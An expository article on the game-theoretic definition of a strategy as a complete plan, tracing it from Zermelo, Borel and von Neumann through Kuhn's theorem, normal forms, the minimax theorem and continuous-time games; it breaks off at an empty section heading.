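# Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of a strategy as a complete plan, and its use in repeated games

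## What von Neumann and Morgenstern meant by a strategy

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. It is fixed before play begins and gives one action for every situation in which the player might have to choose. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, so its "games" include price wars and wage bargaining as well as chess and poker. The mathematician John von Neumann set out this idea of a strategy in a 1928 paper, but most readers met it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt*, the game theorist Reinhard Selten (2001) dates the field from the 1944 book because the 1928 paper had not attracted enough attention to prompt widespread research.

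A game with two coins is enough to show what the definition involves. In matching pennies, each of two players puts down a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the second player wins the first player's coin; if they differ, the first player wins. Suppose the first coin stays hidden until both are down. The second player then has two actions, heads and tails, and also two strategies, since there is only one situation to plan for. Now let the first coin lie open on the table. The second player can still only put down heads or tails. But there are now two situations, and a plan needs an entry for each, which makes four strategies:

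| Strategy | If the first coin shows heads | If the first coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | heads | heads |
| Copy | heads | tails |
| Reverse | tails | heads |
| Always tails | tails | tails |

In any one play the second player uses only one of the two entries in a row, but both are part of the strategy. "Copy" wins whatever the first player does, while heads or tails alone does not. The second player can therefore guarantee a win by seeing the first coin. The list of strategies shows whether the coin is hidden or open, but the list of the second player's actions is the same in both cases.

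### The definition and its defence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four everyday words fixed meanings before they defined a strategy. A *game* is the whole set of rules, and a *play* is one complete run through it. A *move* is an occasion for choosing that the rules provide, and a *choice* is the alternative a player picks on that occasion in a particular play. In matching pennies, the second player's turn to put down a coin is a move, and "heads" is a choice. Chess players use "move" for what the book calls a choice, and game theorists today mostly call it an "action". Von Neumann and Morgenstern also distinguished strategies from rules. Players are free to adopt a bad strategy, but if they break the rules, they are no longer playing that game.

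In section 11.1 of the book, von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine that each player, instead of making each decision when it comes up, as people usually do, makes them all beforehand and begins with "a plan which specifies what choices he will make in every possible situation". They call this plan a strategy. It must specify a choice for every state of information in which the rules could leave the player at that point, so two different courses of events count as one situation if the player cannot tell them apart.

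Von Neumann and Morgenstern argue that a player who decides everything at the start gives up neither freedom nor information, because each decision in the plan is a function of exactly the information the player would have had when making it. Whatever a player can achieve by waiting to see what happens can therefore also be achieved by some strategy. For example, a second player who makes no plan might see heads and put down heads, but would have put down tails on seeing tails. Together, these two responses are the strategy "copy". If the player had written "copy" on a slip of paper and given it to a referee, the referee would have put down the same coin in each case.

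Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, points out that in the 1928 paper each player chooses a strategy without knowing the other players' strategies or the outcome of any chance event. A poker player learns a lot as the hand goes on, but the strategy already accounts for this with different instructions for different cards and bids, so the player has nothing left to learn that could improve the choice of strategy.

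Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a player must do the mental labour of preparing for all eventualities when only one play will take place. They thought this harmless within a mathematical analysis, and it is, because a mathematician can refer to a function without writing out its values. A person playing chess could not do all that work. Their argument also depends on the assumption that the description of the game lists everything the player could come to know or do. A player who notices an unforeseen option partway through the game has no plan for it, and would have done better to wait than to plan in advance.

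Another objection is that the plan covers too much. Von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss this in section 4.1.2, before they introduce the term "strategy", when they describe a set of rules telling a participant how to behave in every conceivable situation. They write that one may call this "unnecessarily inclusive". A theory of rational behaviour would seem to need advice only for the situations that rational people bring about, and if everyone is rational, there will probably be just one sequence of those.

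They reject the objection on two grounds. First, the game may involve chance, and then even perfectly rational players will find themselves in a great variety of situations, some of them "very far from optimum". Second, and in their view more fundamentally, some players may not behave rationally. Suppose a theorist has found rules for each player that are best for that player as long as the others follow theirs. If breaking the rules benefited a player, and particularly if it hurt those who kept to them, few people would accept the rules as a solution. But nobody can work out whether a player would benefit without knowing how the others would respond, so the rules have to cover the response.

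This second argument is the stronger, and it does not depend on anyone being irrational. In matching pennies where the second player sees the first coin, we can judge whether the first player does well to put down heads only if we know what the second player would have done after tails. The second player's plan must therefore cover tails even if the first player never plays it. Both of von Neumann and Morgenstern's arguments concern situations that chance or other people bring about. They do not show that a plan must also cover situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out, though the definition requires this too.

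Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduce the word "strategies" at the end of their book's first chapter, in a passage that mostly explains why the idea will not do everything they had hoped. They had first thought that a solution to a game would be a set of rules for each participant. That works for two players with opposed interests. With three or more, players can form coalitions and pay each other for joining, and the rules cover neither, so von Neumann and Morgenstern looked elsewhere for their general notion of a solution. They kept the sets of rules, now called strategies, as what players choose among. A strategy in this sense need not be a good one. "Reverse" is as much a strategy as "copy", even though it loses every time against an open coin.

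### Trees, information sets and functions

Most game theorists now state the definition in a form that comes from the mathematician Harold Kuhn, who recast the theory in 1953 around a diagram. The *extensive form* of a game is a tree. It starts from a single point and branches at each decision, with one branch for every action available there, and each path through it ends in a result for every player. Selten describes the extensive form as the fullest description of a game. It shows who decides at each point, what that player knows about earlier events, when the game ends and what each player receives. A *history* is the sequence of actions taken so far, so every point in the tree has its own history. If the game involves chance, some branchings represent events such as the roll of a die or the shuffle of a deck, with a known probability on each branch.

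Kuhn grouped decision points into *information sets* to represent what players know. An information set contains the points that the player choosing there cannot tell apart. In matching pennies, the second player has two decision points, one after heads and one after tails. Each is its own information set if the first player's coin is visible, but they form a single set if it is hidden. The tree has the same shape in both versions, and only the grouping differs.

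For each information set *I* at which a player may have to choose, let *A*(*I*) be the set of actions available there. A *pure strategy* for that player is a function *s* that assigns to every such *I* one action *s*(*I*) from *A*(*I*). "Pure" means that the plan involves no randomization. The number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 with the coin open and 2 with the coin hidden.

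Because the function takes information sets as its input, not histories, it cannot depend on facts the player doesn't know. In an example from Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015), an employer calls Yvonne, and she must accept or refuse a job. She might want to say yes if he called her first and no if he called her second, but she isn't told which, so that plan is not one of her strategies. She has one information set and two strategies, yes and no.

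Recent theoretical work still uses this definition. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026), a pure strategy prescribes a single action at each of the player's information sets. By convention, the paper gives actions at different information sets different labels, so "heads after heads" and "heads after tails" are two actions, even though the coin looks the same. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), which extends the theory to more general kinds of uncertainty, also treats a strategy as a complete contingent plan and requires an available choice at each of the agent's information sets.

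A strategy differs from an action as a function differs from one of its values. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide whenever a player has only one information set, as Yvonne does. A strategy also differs from a fixed sequence of actions. A chess player could list twenty moves for White and plan to make them in order, but the tenth might require a bishop that Black has already taken. Even if every move on the list stays legal, a player who follows it can't respond to what he learns during the game. "Always heads" and "always tails" are fixed sequences that count as strategies under the definition, but so do "copy" and "reverse", which no fixed sequence can express.

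In everyday speech, a strategy is usually a general aim or approach, such as expanding abroad or playing for a draw. Writers on business have tried to make that sense precise, and the result is close to the opposite of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. *A Theory of Explicitly Formulated Strategy* defines a firm's strategy as the "smallest set of choices to guide all other choices" and explicitly denies that it is a comprehensive set of decisions. An airline's decision to fly only Airbus A320s could belong to such a strategy, which is valuable because it leaves many later decisions to others while keeping those decisions consistent with each other. In game theory, a strategy already specifies every choice the player might have to make. The player's aim is recorded separately from the strategy, in the numbers attached to the results.

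### Where the idea came from

Game theorists often trace their subject to a 1913 paper on chess by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated it into English and found that most modern accounts credit it with things it does not contain. Zermelo wanted to know whether one could define the value of a chess position mathematically, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". He answered that White can force a win from a given position within *r* moves if and only if there is a non-empty set of possible continuations with two properties. First, every continuation in the set ends in a win for White within *r* moves. Second, wherever Black could have moved differently in one of them, the set contains another continuation that is the same up to that point and then goes on with Black's other move.

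Such a set contains a reply to anything Black might try, so it is very nearly a strategy for White, written as a collection of complete games. It may contain more than one strategy, since it can include several good replies to the same Black move. But Zermelo did not treat the rule for replying as a separate object. He cared more about how long a player in a winning position needs to win, and argued that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König found a gap in that proof in 1927.

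His compatriot László Kalmár closed the gap soon afterwards, and in doing so defined something like a strategy. Kalmár's "tactic" restricts what one player may do while leaving the opponent every legal move. A tactic in the strict sense depends only on the current position, while one in the weak sense may depend on the whole history of play. Schwalbe and Walker report that Kalmár showed that, in the games he studied, a player who can force a win using the history can also force one using only the current position. He proved this for games of pure conflict in which both players see everything, and one should not expect it to carry over to other games.

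The French mathematician Émile Borel had meanwhile come closer to the modern notion. In a 1921 note on two-player games, he described a *méthode de jeu*, or method of play, which Kjeldsen judges to be the same as von Neumann's pure strategy. Borel assumed that each player has a finite number of methods and can choose among them at random. He asked whether a player in a symmetric game could always choose the probabilities so as not to lose on average, whatever the opponent did. He showed that this was possible with three methods of play, and two years later with five. He at first expected it to be impossible with a large number of methods, but by 1926 he was treating the question as open.

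Von Neumann presented his results in Göttingen in December 1926 and published them in 1928. According to a footnote in the paper, he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the page proofs. Borel had started from a list of methods of play. Von Neumann started from a general description of the game, which specifies which events depend on chance and which on a player's free decision, and for each decision, who makes it and which earlier outcomes that player knows. He then introduced the strategy to simplify this description without losing generality. Each player now makes only one choice, that of a complete plan, and a game of any length reduces to a table of plans and results (the *normal form*). For two players whose gains and losses cancel out, he proved the minimax theorem: if players may choose among their strategies by drawing lots, the most that one of them can guarantee on average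 equals the least to which the other can hold that player. According to Schwalbe and Walker, von Neumann also changed the question. The writers on chess had asked how fast a player can win from a winning position, while he asked how a player should act to get a good result when the others are trying to do the same.

In 1953 Maurice Fréchet and von Neumann quarrelled publicly over the credit for game theory. Borel's notes had gone largely unnoticed until Fréchet, a mathematician, arranged for an English translation of three of them. Fréchet presented Borel as the initiator of game theory and played down the minimax theorem, arguing that it follows easily from older results about linear inequalities. He wrote that von Neumann, in proving it, had "simply entered an open door". Von Neumann was furious, according to the translator. In his published reply, which Kjeldsen quotes, he granted that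 Borel had been the first to introduce both pure strategies and the idea of choosing among them at random. But he thought there could be no theory on that basis without the theorem, and that there was "nothing worth publishing" before he had proved it. The two men agreed that Borel was the first to have the concept of a strategy, and disagreed only about how much the theorem mattered.

Kjeldsen defends von Neumann against the charge that his minimax theorem followed easily from known results on linear inequalities. The link to linear inequalities was noticed only after 1928, and his original proof did not use it. Von Neumann's own contribution to the definition of a strategy seems to be the way he derived it, from a full description of what each player knows and when. That description supports the claim that a player loses nothing by planning ahead.

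### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

The numbers at the ends of the tree are *payoffs*, which measure how much each player values each result. In matching pennies, they can be 1 for winning and −1 for losing. When a game involves chance, players have to compare average payoffs, which makes sense only if the sizes of the numbers are meaningful, not just their order. Economists in the 1940s widely held that preferences only rank results. Selten recalls that it was a large change when von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical payoffs from a person's preferences among lotteries. Such payoffs are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, like temperatures.

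A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player. If chance has no part in the game, a profile determines everything that happens, and the sequence of actions it produces is the *path of play*. Different profiles can produce the same path. Suppose the first coin is open and the first player chooses heads. The second player then puts down heads under both "copy" and "always heads", so an onlooker could not tell which strategy the player was using.

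Only one of the two profiles, however, is a *Nash equilibrium*, a profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Heads together with "copy" is an equilibrium because the second player is already winning and the first player would lose with tails too. Heads together with "always heads" is not, because the first player could switch to tails and win. When the coin is hidden, no profile of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since the losing player could always win by choosing the other side.

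John Nash introduced the concept of equilibrium around 1950. Selten notes that it does not appear in full generality in the 1944 book, although today's theory is built around it. He argues that a theory which gives every player one definite recommendation has to recommend an equilibrium. Otherwise at least one player, expecting the others to follow the theory's advice, would do better to ignore it. Equilibrium is therefore necessary for good advice, but not sufficient. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also wanted a recommendation to protect the player even when the opponent acts irrationally.

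The most familiar game in which equilibrium gives an unwelcome answer is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. In the story behind the name they are suspects under separate questioning, and to defect is to inform on the other. A common choice of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives a player the following:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
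|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff in either column, 5 against 3 and 1 against 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 1 when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Each player has a single information set in this game, so their two strategies are the same as their two actions.

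The definition of a strategy as a complete plan begins to matter when the same two people play a game repeatedly. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma for an experiment in the early 1950s. The players played it 100 times, and the results did not seem to support the equilibrium prediction. Nakayama (2006), in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, describes Nash's objection that a hundred repetitions make a different game from a single round. Nash thought that ordinary people in the repeated game would behave more like players following the plan now called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again.

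## How complete plans turn a long game into one table

The prisoner's dilemma fits into a table with two rows and two columns because each player decides only once. A hundred rounds of it, or a game of chess, can also fit into a table if the rows and columns stand for complete plans instead of single actions. This table is the game's normal form, also called its strategic form. For two players, it has a row for each of one player's strategies and a column for each of the other's, and each cell contains the payoffs from that pair of strategies.

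### A game with four dollars

Some games are small enough to write out in full. A referee puts a dollar on the table. Ann can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If she leaves it, the referee adds a second dollar, and Bob can take both or leave them. The referee then adds a third dollar for Ann's next choice and a fourth for Bob's. If Bob leaves all four, they go to Ann. Both players see everything that happens, and each cares only about his or her own money. The tree is a single line with an exit at every decision:

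| Dollars on the table | Who chooses | If that player takes | If that player leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Bob chooses next |
| 2 | Bob | Ann 0, Bob 2 | Ann chooses next |
| 3 | Ann | Ann 3, Bob 0 | Bob chooses next |
| 4 | Bob | Ann 0, Bob 4 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |

To build the normal form, we first list each player's strategies. Ann may have to choose when there is one dollar on the table and again when there are three, so each of her plans has two entries. "Leave, take" means that she leaves one dollar but takes three. She has four plans. Bob also has four plans, with entries for two dollars and four dollars.

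Next we pair one of Ann's plans with one of Bob's and follow them. Suppose both have chosen "leave, take". Ann's first entry is "leave", and Bob's entry for two dollars is also "leave". Ann's entry for three dollars is "take", so the game ends before Bob can use his entry for four dollars. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 0, and we write these numbers in the cell.

The same procedure works for any game played in separate steps. We start with the empty history, look up the action that each plan gives for it, add those actions to the history, and repeat. Each plan has exactly one action for each situation, so the next step is always determined, even if the game never ends. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) deals with games on graphs, studied in computer science, in which the players move from point to point forever, and exactly one infinite play fits a complete strategy profile.

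Doing this for all sixteen pairs gives the normal form of the four-dollar game, with Ann's payoff first in each cell:

| Ann's plan | Bob: take, take | Bob: take, leave | Bob: leave, take | Bob: leave, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take, take | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| take, leave | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| leave, take | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| leave, leave | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

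We can now look for equilibria without going back to the tree. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann's payoff must be the highest in its column and Bob's must be the highest in its row, with ties allowed. Only the four cells at the top left are equilibria. In all of them Ann takes the first dollar, and the referee never puts down the other three.

To fill in the cells, we also need to know what the players want. Bonanno illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah is selfish and greedy, she should steal, because stealing never gets her less money than splitting and sometimes gets her more. But if she is fair-minded and wishes Steven well, she may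 prefer the even split to every other result. Bonanno therefore calls a table of results a "game-frame", which becomes a game only when we add the players' preferences. In the four-dollar game, we add them by assuming that Ann and Bob care only about their own money.

If a game involves chance, a strategy profile determines how likely each path is rather than a single path, and the cell contains the average payoffs. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, uses a variant of matching pennies in which a random draw determines whether different coins or matching coins win. Suppose Bob wins with different coins three times out of four and with matching coins otherwise. If he and Ann put down different coins, he gets 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, which averages 1/2. If their coins match, he averages −1/2. This averaging, which Von Neumann and Morgenstern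 called the "final simplification" of the description of a game, removes chance from the table as a separate participant.

### Why the players can choose at the same time

Ann and Bob take turns in the four-dollar game, but in its normal form they choose a row and a column at the same time. Bob loses nothing by choosing in advance, because his four columns already include his possible responses to what Ann does with the first dollar. When they take turns, he sees that action before he decides anything, but not the rest of her plan. If she leaves the first dollar, he can't tell whether she means to take the three.

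Choosing "at the same time" therefore means choosing without knowing the other player's plan. Bob could write his plan a week after Ann wrote hers, as long as he hadn't read hers. If he had, they would be playing a different game, in which he could choose a separate reply to each of her four plans. That would give him 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 strategies instead of four.

Using the table also means assuming that Ann and Bob will carry out their plans, as if they had programmed two machines and left the room. Game theorists disagree about whether the table preserves everything that matters in the tree, mainly because a person who reaches the three dollars may no longer want to do what she planned.

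### How fast the table grows

A player's number of strategies grows quickly because it is the product of the numbers of actions available at each information set. With two actions at each of *n* information sets, the player has 2ⁿ strategies, so each additional information set doubles the number.

Suppose the referee in the take-it-or-leave-it game has 100 dollars instead of four. The tree is still easy to draw, with 100 decisions and 101 ways for the game to end. But Ann and Bob have 50 decisions each, so each has 2⁵⁰ strategies, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The table has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, roughly 10³⁰.

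The number of plans grows even faster in chess. White has 20 possible opening moves, and Black has 20 replies to each. A plan for Black's first turn must specify a reply to every opening, so there are 20²⁰ such plans, or about 10²⁶. White's second turn can come after any of 400 histories, with around 20 moves available after each, so White has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ plans for the first two turns. Nobody will ever write out the full table, and game theorists don't need to. They use the table form to prove results about all finite two-player games at once, because the reduction gives these games the same simple form, however complicated their rules are.

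### Revealing a plan, and the minimax theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the table to analyze games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The table for such a game needs to list only Ann's payoffs, since Bob's are the same numbers with the opposite sign. But Ann's best row depends on which column Bob picks, and his best column depends on which row she picks, so neither can work out a best choice first.

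Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the game with two others that are easy to analyse. In the *minorant* game, Ann has to reveal her strategy before Bob chooses his, and in the *majorant* game the order is reversed. In poker, revealing a strategy would mean disclosing a complete plan for every possible hand, though not the cards actually held. Ann can do no better in the minorant game than in the real one, and no worse in the majorant game, so the values of these two games bound what she can expect.

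Ann's payoff is *a*(*i*, *j*) when she plays row *i* and Bob plays column *j*. If Ann has to reveal her row, Bob will answer with the column that is worst for her, so she should pick the row whose smallest entry is largest. This gives her maxᵢ minⱼ *a*(*i*, *j*). If Bob has to reveal his column, he should pick the one whose largest entry is smallest, which leaves Ann with minⱼ maxᵢ *a*(*i*, *j*). The first number never exceeds the second, because the entry where any row and column meet is at least the row's minimum and at most the column's maximum.

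According to *Theory of Games of Strategy* (1956), a RAND Corporation survey, the two numbers are equal exactly when the table has a saddle point, an entry that is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. In that case, Ann could announce her plan in advance, and Bob could not use the information to reduce her payoff.

When there is no saddle point, having to reveal a plan is costly. Suppose Ann and Bob each put down a hidden coin. Ann loses 2 if the coins match, wins 3 with heads against tails, and wins 1 with tails against heads:

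| Ann's payoff | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | −2 | 3 |
| Ann: tails | 1 | −2 |

If Ann has to reveal her choice, Bob matches it and she gets −2. If Bob has to reveal his, he does best with heads, and Ann answers with tails and gets 1. So Ann should expect something between −2 and 1, which is too wide a range to be much help.

A lottery over strategies closes the gap. Suppose Ann picks heads with probability 3/8 and tails with probability 5/8. If Bob plays heads, her average payoff is 3/8 × (−2) + 5/8 × 1 = −1/8. If he plays tails, it is 3/8 × 3 + 5/8 × (−2), which is also −1/8. She can tell Bob these probabilities and still be sure of −1/8 on average, because they don't reveal which side she picked. Bob can hold her average to −1/8, whatever she does, by playing heads with probability 5/8. The game is therefore worth −1/8 to Ann. She loses an eighth of a coin per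 play on average, even though her possible winnings of 3 and 1 add up to the same as her possible losses of 2 and 2.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this always works if both players have finitely many strategies. Let *x* be Ann's lottery over rows, *y* Bob's lottery over columns, and *E*(*x*, *y*) Ann's average payoff. Then there is a number *v*, the value of the game, such that

max over *x* of min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

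Who reveals a strategy first no longer matters, as long as the result of the player's lottery stays secret. Rapsch's variant of matching pennies illustrates this. A draw settles which coins win, and three times out of four Bob wins if the coins differ. If he sees Ann's coin before choosing his own, he can average 1/2. If he can't see it, Ann holds him to zero by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. He still averages zero in equilibrium if he learns the result of the draw but not Ann's choice, because either coin he picks is equally likely to match hers.

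The theorem does not cover every table with infinitely many rows. A table can have infinitely many rows when a player chooses what share of an army to send to each target. *Theory of Games of Strategy* reports that optimal lotteries exist if each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff varies continuously with both numbers, but may not exist if the payoff can jump.

### Solving games without the table

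Chess players do not need lotteries, because both see everything. We can in principle start from the final positions and work backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best continuation for the player whose move it is, until the opening position has a value too. Either White has a strategy that always wins, or Black has one, or each has a strategy that never loses. The enormous table of chess strategies therefore has a saddle point.

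Researchers who want to find such a strategy search the tree without writing out the table. They call a game *weakly* solved when they know its value and a way of playing that secures this value from the opening position, whatever the opponent does. The game is *strongly* solved when they know the best action in every legal position, however the players got there.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but their programs had to examine only a tiny fraction. A proof that Black can avoid losing needs just one good move for each position where Black has to choose, as long as it covers all of White's replies. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported a weak solution of Othello, in which perfect play also leads to a draw. Strong solutions exist for smaller problems, such as Connect Four, which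 has 4.5 trillion positions, and chess endings with at most seven pieces.

A weak solution is not a complete strategy as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it, because it covers everything the opponent might do but leaves out the positions that its own moves avoid. If someone takes over a half-finished game of checkers from a player who didn't follow the solution, it may have no entry for the position on the board. A weak solution of checkers also guarantees only a draw, so if the opponent blunders, it may still lead to a draw from a winning position.

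Poker is harder because the players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy usually has to involve chance. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues "essentially" weakly solved heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker for two players with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Their program assigned a probability to each action at each information set and improved these probabilities by playing against itself. They added "essentially" because the resulting strategy is not exact, but even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand against it on average.

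### When a profile determines no path, or too many

The table can be built only if every profile leads to exactly one path, and this condition can fail when players can act at any moment instead of in separate steps. Some continuous-time games still meet it. *Theory of Games of Strategy* describes a contest in which each player acts once, at a time of his choosing, with a chance of success that rises as he waits. If each sees at once when the other acts, both should wait until their chances of success add up to 1. A player whose opponent has already acted and failed should wait until success is certain. Together, these rules give each player a complete plan, and any two such plans determine what happens.

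When players can react to each other at every moment, their complete plans may not determine a single path of play. In an example from *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, two players each choose 0 or 1 at every moment, like setting a switch to off or on. Both plan to be off if both switches have been off at all earlier moments, and on otherwise. This gives an action for every possible history. The plans fit a path where both switches stay off forever, but they also fit one where both are off up to and including noon and on at every moment after that. There is no first moment after noon, so at any moment after noon the switches have already been on, and the plans require them to be on. A second past noon, for example, they were already on half a second earlier. The switches could come on after any other time instead of noon, so the two plans fit infinitely many paths.

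This could not happen in a game with rounds, because some round would have to be the first with a switch on, and the plan still requires the switch to be off in that round.

The thesis shows that some pairs of plans fit no permitted path if a switch must stay in each new position for at least a short while, a rule meant to remove the extra paths. This happens, for example, when both players plan to have their switches on at time zero and off at every later moment. In the normal form, the cell for this pair of plans would have no possible entry, while the cell for the first pair would have infinitely many.

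Most work on continuous-time games restricts the strategies instead. *Strategies in Deterministic Totally-Ordered-Time Games* (2022) describes a proposal by Kamada and Rao under which a player may act only finitely often in any finite stretch of time, and some path of play must be consistent with the player's strategy whatever the others do. The paper proposes its own restriction and requires it to exclude no strategies when time is discrete, since no restriction is needed there. In another approach, which *A Note on the Definition of Strategies in Opportunity Hunting Games* (2025) traces to the optimal control literature, each player names a series of dates and commits to a course of action from each date to the next.

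Such restrictions give every profile a single path, but Rapsch objects that they give up the idea of a strategy as any complete plan the rules allow. If we exclude a plan because of what it would lead to later, what a player may do now depends on future decisions. Rapsch instead asks which games work without such restrictions, and calls them *well-posed*. From any history in a well-posed game, every profile leads to exactly one result, and every result that is still possible follows from some profile.

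Whether a game is well-posed depends on how its moments are ordered. A set of moments is *well-ordered* if every non-empty part of it has a first moment. Rounds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-ordered, but the moments of an afternoon are not, because there is no first moment after noon. Rapsch proves that well-ordered time is enough to make a game well-posed, for a broad class of games described by paths of action over time. Well-ordered time is not strictly necessary, since some continuous-time games are well-posed too. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch's doctoral thesis, sharpens the result by showing that games in this class are well-posed if and only if the relevant part of the time line is well-ordered.

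Even when a game moves in discrete steps, strategies may not determine a single course of play if the game has no beginning. Imagine a man who has always existed and who plans to ring a bell on any given day if and only if he has never rung it before. If he rings it one day, he had not rung it on any earlier day, so his plan required him to ring it the day before. If he never rings it, he breaks his plan every day. *Games with infinite past* (2025) studies games without a first move and finds two ways this can fail. Each player's strategy may be possible to follow on its own even though no course of play is consistent with all the players' strategies together. In some games, a single player's strategy is consistent with a continuum of courses of play.

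Chance events in continuous time raise a further problem. Game theorists usually treat chance as an additional player, "nature", who follows a randomized strategy. But many models in finance and engineering use Brownian motion, a random path that constantly changes direction, and the game is ill-posed if nature remembers the past and can choose a new value at every moment. Rapsch therefore takes chance out of the tree by using a *stochastic extensive form*, in which a single draw at the start selects one tree from a forest and the players gradually learn about the draw. Only people have strategies, and the game is well-posed exactly when each tree in the forest is.

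The thesis shows that treating continuous time as a series of very short rounds, and letting their length shrink to zero, can lose information about who acted first and who reacted. Suppose one player switches off after one short round and the other, having seen this, switches off a round later. However short the rounds are, the order of the moves is clear. In the limit, both players are on at time zero and off at every later moment, so the path no longer shows that one was responding to the other.

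## Drawing lots over whole plans or at each decision

In von Neumann's minimax theorem, players draw lots over whole plans before play begins. The poker program of Bowling and colleagues instead drew lots for each action when it had to act. That form of poker has too many plans for anyone to list, so it matters whether a player loses anything by randomizing at each decision.

A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over complete plans. A *behaviour strategy* assigns each information set its own lottery over the actions available there, and the player draws from these lotteries independently as the game goes on. In the game with four dollars, describing one of Ann's mixed strategies takes three numbers, because she has four plans and their probabilities sum to one. Describing a behaviour strategy takes two numbers, the probability of taking one dollar and the probability of taking three. In the version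 with 100 dollars, a behaviour strategy takes 50 numbers and a mixed strategy takes about 1.1 quadrillion.

Ann can turn a behaviour strategy into a mixed one by tossing all her coins before the game and writing down the results. The probability of each plan is then the product of the probabilities of its entries. If she takes one dollar with probability 1/2 and three with probability 1/4, she draws "leave, take" with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Turning a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy is less obvious, because its entries can depend on each other. Ann could draw "take, take" half the time and "leave, leave" the other half, and no pair of independent tosses produces that lottery.

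### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved in 1953 that such links make no difference to a player with *perfect recall*, who never forgets what they knew or did earlier. For every mixed strategy, such a player has a behaviour strategy that leads to each possible end of the game with the same probability, whatever the others do. The converse also holds, so the player can replace either kind of strategy with an equivalent one of the other kind without changing anyone's average payoff.

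Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define perfect recall in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A player's *experience* at a history is the ordered list of information sets at which that player has had to choose, with the action taken at each. Perfect recall means that any two histories in the same information set give the player the same experience. If the experiences differed, a player who remembered them could tell the histories apart, so the histories would not belong in the same information set.

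The proof converts a mixed strategy into conditional probabilities. At each information set, we keep only the plans whose earlier entries allow play to get there, and ask what share of their total probability belongs to plans that choose a given action next:

probability of *a* at *I* = (total probability of plans that allow *I* and choose *a* there) ÷ (total probability of plans that allow *I*).

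Suppose Ann draws her plan with the probabilities in the second column:

| Ann's plan | Original mixed strategy | Mixed strategy rebuilt from the separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| take, take | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| take, leave | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| leave, take | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| leave, leave | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ann can reach the first decision under all four plans. Those in which she takes the dollar have a total probability of 0.4, so she should take it with probability 0.4. She can reach the three-dollar decision only under the two plans in which she leaves the first dollar. Their total probability is 0.6, of which "leave, take" makes up 0.2, so she should take three dollars with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. She then leaves the first dollar and is ready to take three with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which matches the original probability of "leave, take". Counting all four plans at the second decision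 would give the wrong result, because the plans with "take" as their second entry have a total probability of 0.3, and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The third column shows each plan's probability when we multiply the probabilities from the separate lotteries. The two plans that take the first dollar now have slightly different probabilities, but Ann never uses their second entries, so nobody could notice the difference.

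The same calculation works in longer games because the numerator at one decision is the denominator at the player's next one. Multiplying the probabilities along a path cancels everything except the total probability of the plans that make all those choices, which is their probability under the original mixed strategy. If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches that information set, and any lottery can be used there. Perfect recall matters because the same ratio must apply to every history in an information set. If a player could reach the same information set after different actions of his own, different plans would allow different histories in it.

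Textbooks usually prove that if a game has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy (for example, Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013, *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*). Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

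### A player made of two people

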